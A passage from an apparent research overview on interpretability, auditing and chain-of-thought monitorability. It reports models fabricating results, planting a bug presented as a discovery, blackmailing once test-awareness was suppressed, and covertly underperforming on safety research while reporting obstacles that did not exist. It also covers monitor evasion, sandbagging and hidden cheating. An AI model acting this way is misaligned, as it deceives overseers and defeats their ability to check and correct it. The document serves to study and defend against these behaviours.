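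The rule is less useful for someone choosing a model. A hospital benefits from fewer false answers whether safety research or a larger training run reduces them, so a benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something the hospital needs. The correlation also doesn't show that capability causes the improvement, because the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training.

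To show that a safety method works, developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by comparing the same model with and without the method. If they can only compare different models, they can check whether the new model scores higher than its capability would predict.

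## Experiments on what happens inside a model

Comparing scores can show that one model fails less often than another, but not why a model gave a particular answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanation, which accounts for a single output, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's inner workings. Both can produce convincing but false explanations. Researchers can best test these explanations with experiments in which they change something inside the model or already know what they should find.

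### Scoring words and pixels

Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Yang and colleagues divide them into methods that perturb the input, methods that use gradients and methods that use attention. The simplest is to delete one word and see how far the output falls, but this fails if two words are each sufficient. Suppose a model's score for pneumonia is

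f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if the patient's note contains "consolidation" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "crackles". With both words present, f is 1. Deleting either word leaves f at 1, so each gets a score of 0, even though deleting both would bring f down to 0. The gradient is no better, because a slight decrease in x₁ or x₂ doesn't change f either.

Integrated gradients, a widely used method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as an empty note, to the real input x:

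scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each word scores 0.5 and the scores add up to the whole change in f. However, the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, every black pixel scores 0, so the scores would be useless for explaining why a model called a banana black.

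Attention weights are an unreliable measure of a token's importance because they only partly determine how much the token contributes when a layer combines information across the text. The layer multiplies each weight by a list of numbers called a value vector, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is near zero. Later layers may also make little use of even a large contribution.

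In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for attribution maps of images. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and computed the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Maps from plain gradients did, but guided backpropagation, a variant popular for its sharp pictures, produced nearly the same map for the random network because it mostly traced edges in the image. Passing this check doesn't show that a map is faithful, because the check only rules out methods that largely ignore the model.

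### From a readable signal to a cause

Since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, researchers test for use by intervening on the activations. Let h be the activations at one token and v a direction of length 1 that seems to stand for a concept. The basic interventions are

adding the concept: h + αv

removing it: h − (v·h)v

replacing it with another concept w: h − (v·h)v + (v·h)w

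Researchers can also copy a whole set of activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. If the output changes as expected for the concept being tested, those activations help cause the output.

A signal can be readable inside a model even when the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the replacement reliably changed the answers only when the model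 had to name the language or draw an inference from it. A probe would not have revealed this difference, because the language was about equally readable in all these tasks.

Interventions can also give misleading results. A large edit may push the activations to values that never occur in normal use, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers therefore compare the edit with one of the same size in a random direction. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still have the information elsewhere, just as the note about pneumonia contained two words that were each sufficient.

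### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to find a direction before they can intervene on it. A probe finds one for a property they have already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates without needing a property specified in advance. Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than a layer has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. The concepts can be separated because only a few are active at once.

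The autoencoder is a small network that turns h into a long list of feature strengths zᵢ, none of them negative, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features. The coefficient λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for using fewer features.

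Suppose that h contains only two numbers and that the autoencoder has three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" with (0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times "bridge" plus 1.6 times "San Francisco", and it also equals 2 times "Golden Gate Bridge". Training favours the second description because its penalty is 2λ, compared with 2.8λ for the first. An autoencoder with room for only two features might have produced the first, and the activation alone doesn't show which description the model itself uses.

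The penalty itself also causes some error. With λ = 0.4, the loss for the single feature is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1.8 instead of the correct 2. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

After training, the features are numbered but have no labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The label can be wrong or too narrow, so researchers need to test it on new texts and by intervening on the feature.

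Some features respond to both text and images. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, using only text, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was also active for photographs of it. When they held the feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature affected its output. This shows that a concept can have the same representation in text and in images, though a model may still treat the two differently. Yang and colleagues still list the transfer of explanations between text and other kinds of input as an open problem.

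### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one answer. Researchers first replace some of the model's components with sparse features. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If they treat the resulting model as linear around that prompt, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by its effect per unit of activation.

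Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In one example, they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make the answer "Austin" more likely. A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the graph by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state to reach the answer.

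The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even a successful graph explains one prompt, and it describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". The researchers also compared the model's internal procedure for addition with the model's own description of it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that what the model reported had little to do with how it reached the sum.

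### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, is cheaper than either of these because it needs no trained autoencoder. It finds words that a model is disposed to produce, now or later. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations in layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ those in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative of the second with respect to the first measures how a small change early on carries through to the end. Averaging it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

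J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read an activation, the lens applies J_ℓ and then the model's usual conversion from activations to token scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The output is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the general tendency to say a word with its particular use in that prompt.

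To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

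The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", so replacing it could have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also replaced the answer itself at different depths. Replacing the intermediate concept worked at layers about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the answer.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues examined which part of a concept's representation affects the model's answer. They represented each intermediate concept by its average activations over several prompts, as a simple probe would, and split the result into two parts. The first part, a combination of at most 25 of the lens's word directions, accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but replacing it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Replacing the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers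 also held the word directions fixed. A probe may therefore detect a concept mostly through activity that has little effect on the answer.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across many layers. The model then almost always failed at two-step questions, but it classified sentiment, extracted answers from a passage and did multiple-choice tests about as well as before. The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which depends on the word directions, and automatic processing, which doesn't. The paper compares this division to the difference between thoughts a person can describe and the unnoticed control of posture and breathing. It takes no position on whether the resemblance has any bearing on consciousness.

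The lens lists only concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to each other. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Replacements also worked less well in a broader test, where the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question. Only 76 of 192 attempts gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength, and replacements worked particularly badly for numbers. Anthropic invited commentary from outside experts, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

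### Internal evidence in audits of Claude

Anthropic has used the lens on cases from its audits of models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses a conversation in which an automated auditor gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model did not mention these results and instead reported research progress it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was processing the search results. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared where the model changed course, and "fake" as it began to describe the change.

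These cases show that the lens can reveal something the model's output leaves out. But the researchers chose them because they were interesting, so they don't show how useful the lens would be as an alarm. An operator would also need to know how often the lens shows "fake" or "panic" in the millions of conversations where nothing is wrong.

An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence on whether models behave well because they detect that they are being tested. The model had access to a company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it said that the scenario was a test. Researchers then removed the directions in the model's activations for words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail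 in 13 of 180.

If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered half of the runs would be about 1 in 8,000. That figure assumes independent runs, but they came from only six prompts, and the researchers had picked the words from those same prompts. The effect could be smaller elsewhere. Even so, the result means good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use if the model detects the test. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so detecting the test was only part of the reason it refused.

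### Models trained to hide something

Auditors of ordinary models can't check their conclusions against a known answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made such a check possible by training a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for its training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that succeeded could examine the model's parameters and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. The result suggests that broad access helps, but it doesn't isolate the value of looking at internals, because the training data contained strong clues. Outside auditors also rarely get to search a model's training data.

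Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even for unrelated questions such as a multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the model with the hidden aim. This signal is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to count. Someone who didn't would have to pick them out from long lists at many layers.

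Their other example was a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent at the start of its answers and almost absent from a normal model's. The signal was already substantial after the model was trained on documents describing the cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating, so it may partly reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intention to deceive.

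In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models so that they could compare tools on more than one or two. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then gave every model either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

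The investigator was also a model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with its target, and the researchers gave it one further tool at a time. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times. The table gives results over all 56 models for some of the tools.

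| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing how the reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

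The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. On the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With 224 runs for the chat-only investigator, this gain is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools lowered success by between three and four percentage points. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 of the models with the weaker training, which may explain part of the difference.

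For the hardest targets, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%. That is a poor result for a method that allows ten guesses. Real hidden behaviour may be even harder to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave traces that are easy to read, and behaviour that emerges gradually might not leave such traces.

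Sparse autoencoders made a clear difference in one case, where some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder's features, which pointed to governance and criticism of government. It did better with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language (14 runs) and with two of the tools that have no access to the model's internals (15 runs each).

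An investigator can also get the right evidence from a tool and still fail to reach the right conclusion. For the models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools, so these results don't establish the limit of what a model's internals can reveal.

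### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

The audits test the tool and the investigator together. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the features more directly by using them to train probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page, and used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A feature that captures a concept cleanly should help most when examples are few or unreliable, so they also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed test conditions.

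For most of the comparisons, they imagined a researcher who trains several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved results on separate test data. This avoids the error of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever scored best on the test data.

With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without it. The autoencoder probe gave no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. When labels were wrong or conditions changed, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better. One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The main findings also held on Llama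 3.1 8B.

An autoencoder's errors in reconstructing a model's activations can be large. When OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features in 2024, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. An explanation based on those features therefore omits much of what made GPT-4 capable, and the missing part may matter for safety.

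Features can also be unstable. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from a Llama model, but with different random starting values, shared only about 30% of their features. Each set may still be useful, but it is hard to argue that a feature is one of the model's own basic concepts if a second run doesn't find it.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that probes and autoencoders have different purposes. A probe needs labelled examples of a property that somebody has already thought of, while an autoencoder can suggest new properties to investigate. The regulation case supports this, since the investigator had no examples of the behaviour to train a probe on. Labelled features can also expose a probe's mistakes. In a task about the phrase "living room", the autoencoder probe used eight features, one of which concerned scientific equipment. Keeping only the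 feature that plainly matched the task improved the probe's results under changed conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks, and cite earlier successes at removing bias from classifiers and finding flaws in a reward model. But they found that simpler methods gave similar results in several uses that others had suggested, including finding errors in datasets.

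### Judging methods by their use

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that an interpretability method should outperform the best simple alternative on a real task. Many earlier studies had judged autoencoders by reconstruction error, which developers can reduce without making the features more useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. By Kantamneni and colleagues' standard, the simple probe in Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards is one of the strongest successes.

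A probe that predicts errors may be valuable to a hospital without revealing what caused them, so good performance on a task isn't enough if the purpose is to explain. The practical test of an explanation is whether knowledge of the internals lets researchers predict the effect of a change.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Haiku 4.5. If reasoning passes through words that the model might say, then teaching the model what to say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They interrupted tasks at random points, asked for a reflection on ethical principles and trained the model only on the reflection. They then tested the model without asking for a reflection, having it write a progress report after a previous agent had faked a software bug. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for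 words like "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

The explanation was less complete in a second test, in which the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the word directions raised it to 0.23. But the removal also made the untrained model worse, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. About three quarters of the difference between the two models therefore remained, and the lens doesn't show what caused it.

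## Tests of the reasoning a model writes out

A model's chain of thought is much easier to examine than its activations because the model writes it in ordinary language. It could also be a real explanation of the answer. The model writes it before answering, and every token of the answer depends on the tokens before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't.

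The reasoning a model writes out may not be faithful to what caused its answer. The model does much of its computation in activations that never become text, and it may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Reinforcement learning also usually rewards the right answer, whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

### Adding a hint

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question on its own, then ask it again with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

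Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, the right answer to every example in the prompt was (A), which made the models more likely to answer (A) on the next question. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

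In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length disclose the hints they use. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer left in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint the model had used was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions.

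More recent rates are higher, but they depend heavily on the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 models and 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, 69.7% of the answers had faithful reasoning, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second scoring method gave an average of 82.6% and reversed some rankings. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored well above the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think with the judge (81.0% against 56.9%) but below it with the second method (71.9% against 80.2%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the judge, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model.

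If a model's reasoning rarely mentions the hints that influence its answers, a reader can't infer much when a hint isn't mentioned. Suppose that a hint influences half of a model's answers, and that the reasoning mentions it in 25% of those cases and never in the others. When the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it influenced the answer falls only from 50% to 43%. If the disclosure rate were 90%, the probability would fall to 9%.

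However, when the hint is a professor's opinion, the model can copy the suggested letter without any intermediate steps, so it does not need to write about the hint. Failing to mention such a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model could also leave out a plan that takes many steps to work out.

### Changing the reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the chain of thought short, inserted a mistake and had the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, it probably didn't depend on the removed part.

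The results varied widely between tasks. Shortening the reasoning often changed the answers to algebra problems but rarely changed those to easy science questions. Filler didn't improve accuracy, which suggests the benefit of reasoning came from its content and not from extra computation time. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

These edits show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it mentions every important cause. A chain of thought could be essential to a calculation and still omit the hint that determined which calculation to do. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake.

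### Monitorability

Someone trying to catch a model misbehaving may not need a complete explanation of its behaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another model, can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. If a coding agent writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program, a monitor can raise an alarm even if the text doesn't explain why the agent chose to cheat. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore treats reasoning as potentially useful evidence even when it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. Conversely, faithful reasoning may be too terse for a monitor to follow.

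In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) introduced three kinds of test. Intervention tests change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions and ask which steps the model took. Outcome-property tests ask about behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is

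g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score for other developers to use, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

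Intervention tests have to allow for answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose that a model picks the hinted option 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it. If the hint never puts the model off that option, it caused 50 of those 80 percentage points, or 62.5% of the hinted answers. Now suppose that the monitor reports the hint's influence in half of all the hinted answers. The score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the two figures:

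0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

This is the most favourable interpretation, because it assumes that the hint caused every reported answer. If the monitor instead flagged all the answers the model would have given anyway, which are 37.5% of the total, it would have caught only 0.125 / 0.625, or 20%, of the answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* derives upper and lower bounds of this kind, but here they are too far apart to judge whether the monitor is good.

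### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the open

The main argument for relying on monitors is that a model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only so many successive steps before it produces the next token. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies this to safety: if a harmful action requires reasoning, a monitorable chain of thought must contain the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. The argument also assumes that the model writes its intermediate results in language people understand.

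Experiments in 2025 gave some support to the idea that written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to complete a task. METR repeated the hint test, which checks whether a model's reasoning reveals its use of a clue in the prompt, with clues that took work to decode. When the models couldn't use a clue without reasoning, their reasoning almost always showed them using it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning, unless they received a lot of help.

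*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) presents evidence against the general form of the argument. It distinguishes several levels of necessity. At level 0, the reasoning should reveal an important influence in every case. At level 1, it has to do so only when the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. Earlier work had shown failures only at level 0, but this paper shows them at level 1 and at a further level 2.

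A model that needs to write out its reasoning can still leave out something that influenced its answer. For example, a model that assesses loan applications may need many written steps to work out whether an applicant can afford the repayments. The applicant's name could still change the decision in a borderline case, because reacting to a name takes no written steps. A monitor would see a necessary and correct calculation and miss the bias. Written reasoning is more likely to reveal a complicated sabotage plan, because the model has to work out the harmful part itself in those steps.

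Written reasoning also covers less of what models do as they improve, because they can do more without writing anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks without reasoning than earlier models could, including some that require an immediate numeric answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks models can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

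### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers who penalise bad thoughts in a model's reasoning to make it safer may remove the evidence of bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 0.9 points if a monitor finds an intention to cheat in its reasoning. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while cheating always passes.

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
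|---|---|
| Cheating, with the intention written down | 0.1 |
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with nothing incriminating written down | 1.0 |

Penalizing a model when its written reasoning reveals cheating makes honesty more rewarding than open cheating, but cheating without revealing it is still the most rewarding. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in practice that moderate pressure at first reduced cheating, but under too much pressure the model kept cheating while its reasoning revealed less of its intention.

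OpenAI tries to keep the graders used in reinforcement learning from seeing the chain of thought. If the reasoning has no direct effect on the reward, the model has less incentive to make it look good. Graders have sometimes seen the reasoning by accident, including during the training of GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy because it expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would eventually damage monitorability.

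Even when graders can't see the reasoning, training a model to write acceptable answers can change how it reasons, because the same parameters produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the suspected causes of reasoning becoming harder to monitor, along with rewards that fail to specify what the developer wants. Training a model to reason more briefly can also weaken the link between what it writes and what it does, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026).

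Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training to restore that link. It raises the mutual information between the chain of thought C and the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If a model takes either of two actions with equal probability and writes the same text before both, the mutual information is 0. If the text always reveals which action will follow, it is 1 bit. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this training recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models without that loss. A private code that only the model understood would score equally well under the formula, so developers would still need to check that people can read the reasoning.

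### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card compares the two using Guan and colleagues' tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Nobody told the models to evade anything in this comparison.

| What the monitor sees besides the input | Astra's g-mean² compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at long lengths |
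| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the gap in the first row arises because Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and leaves out information the monitor needs. Comparing the models at equal lengths therefore understates the change for users, who choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

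In two tests, longer reasoning didn't close the gap. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. The hint tests of 2023 found the same failure. Some of the improvement in the second row is real, since Astra's final answers more often cite the added information they relied on. In another test, Astra scored higher than Sol only because it hid a violation less well.

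OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an earlier study of more than 13 models in which most scored below 10% and reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. In Astra, by contrast, controllability rose during reinforcement learning.

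In other tests, the models were told to carry out sabotage without the monitor noticing. Astra evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning much more often than Sol did. Evasion was close to zero when the monitor was tuned to catch as much as possible and could also see the models' actions. OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority, the level that pages the security team. When told to, Astra could also deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited mainly to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

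Some of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol is hard to interpret because Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, but it judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. The two models could have misbehaved equally often if the monitor caught Astra's violations less than half as often as Sol's. Tests that check actions directly avoid this problem, and Astra did better on several of them. In one, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

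### Disputed causes and later reports

OpenAI has not established why Astra's reasoning became more controllable. It is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it observes that controllability rose along with the ability to work without reasoning. It also rules out architecture as a particular cause of the change, though architecture may still have reduced monitorability in other ways.

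Astra's architecture matters because the model is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token and so can do more computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the criticism by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability (Fortune, 2026). People on both sides of the dispute had signed a position paper in July 2025 that called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026).

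A later OpenAI study, which the Russian business outlet Инк summarises, covered models from GPT-5 to Astra. It attributes the decline in transparency partly to greater ability and partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. In some of its tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so controllability is only an indirect measure of the danger. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

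OpenAI has since found a case outside tests of deliberate evasion, and *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes its account. Researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist on safety research tasks. In a coding test, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the prompt presented the task as safety research and about 16% when it presented a matched task as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors raised no alarm, even though the behaviour had slowed real work. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested that Astra treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly.

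The trend continued in OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still detect particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

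## Studies of how people rely on answers and explanations

Most of a model's answers go to a person who has to decide whether to accept them. Researchers study these decisions by giving people a model's advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it.

### Measuring reliance

In the standard experiment, people first answer questions alone as a baseline. They then answer similar questions with a model's advice, and some of them also see an explanation. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject.

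Suppose a model advises people on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and answers 80 correctly. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Advice only | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 70% |
| Correct final answers | 70 | 78 |

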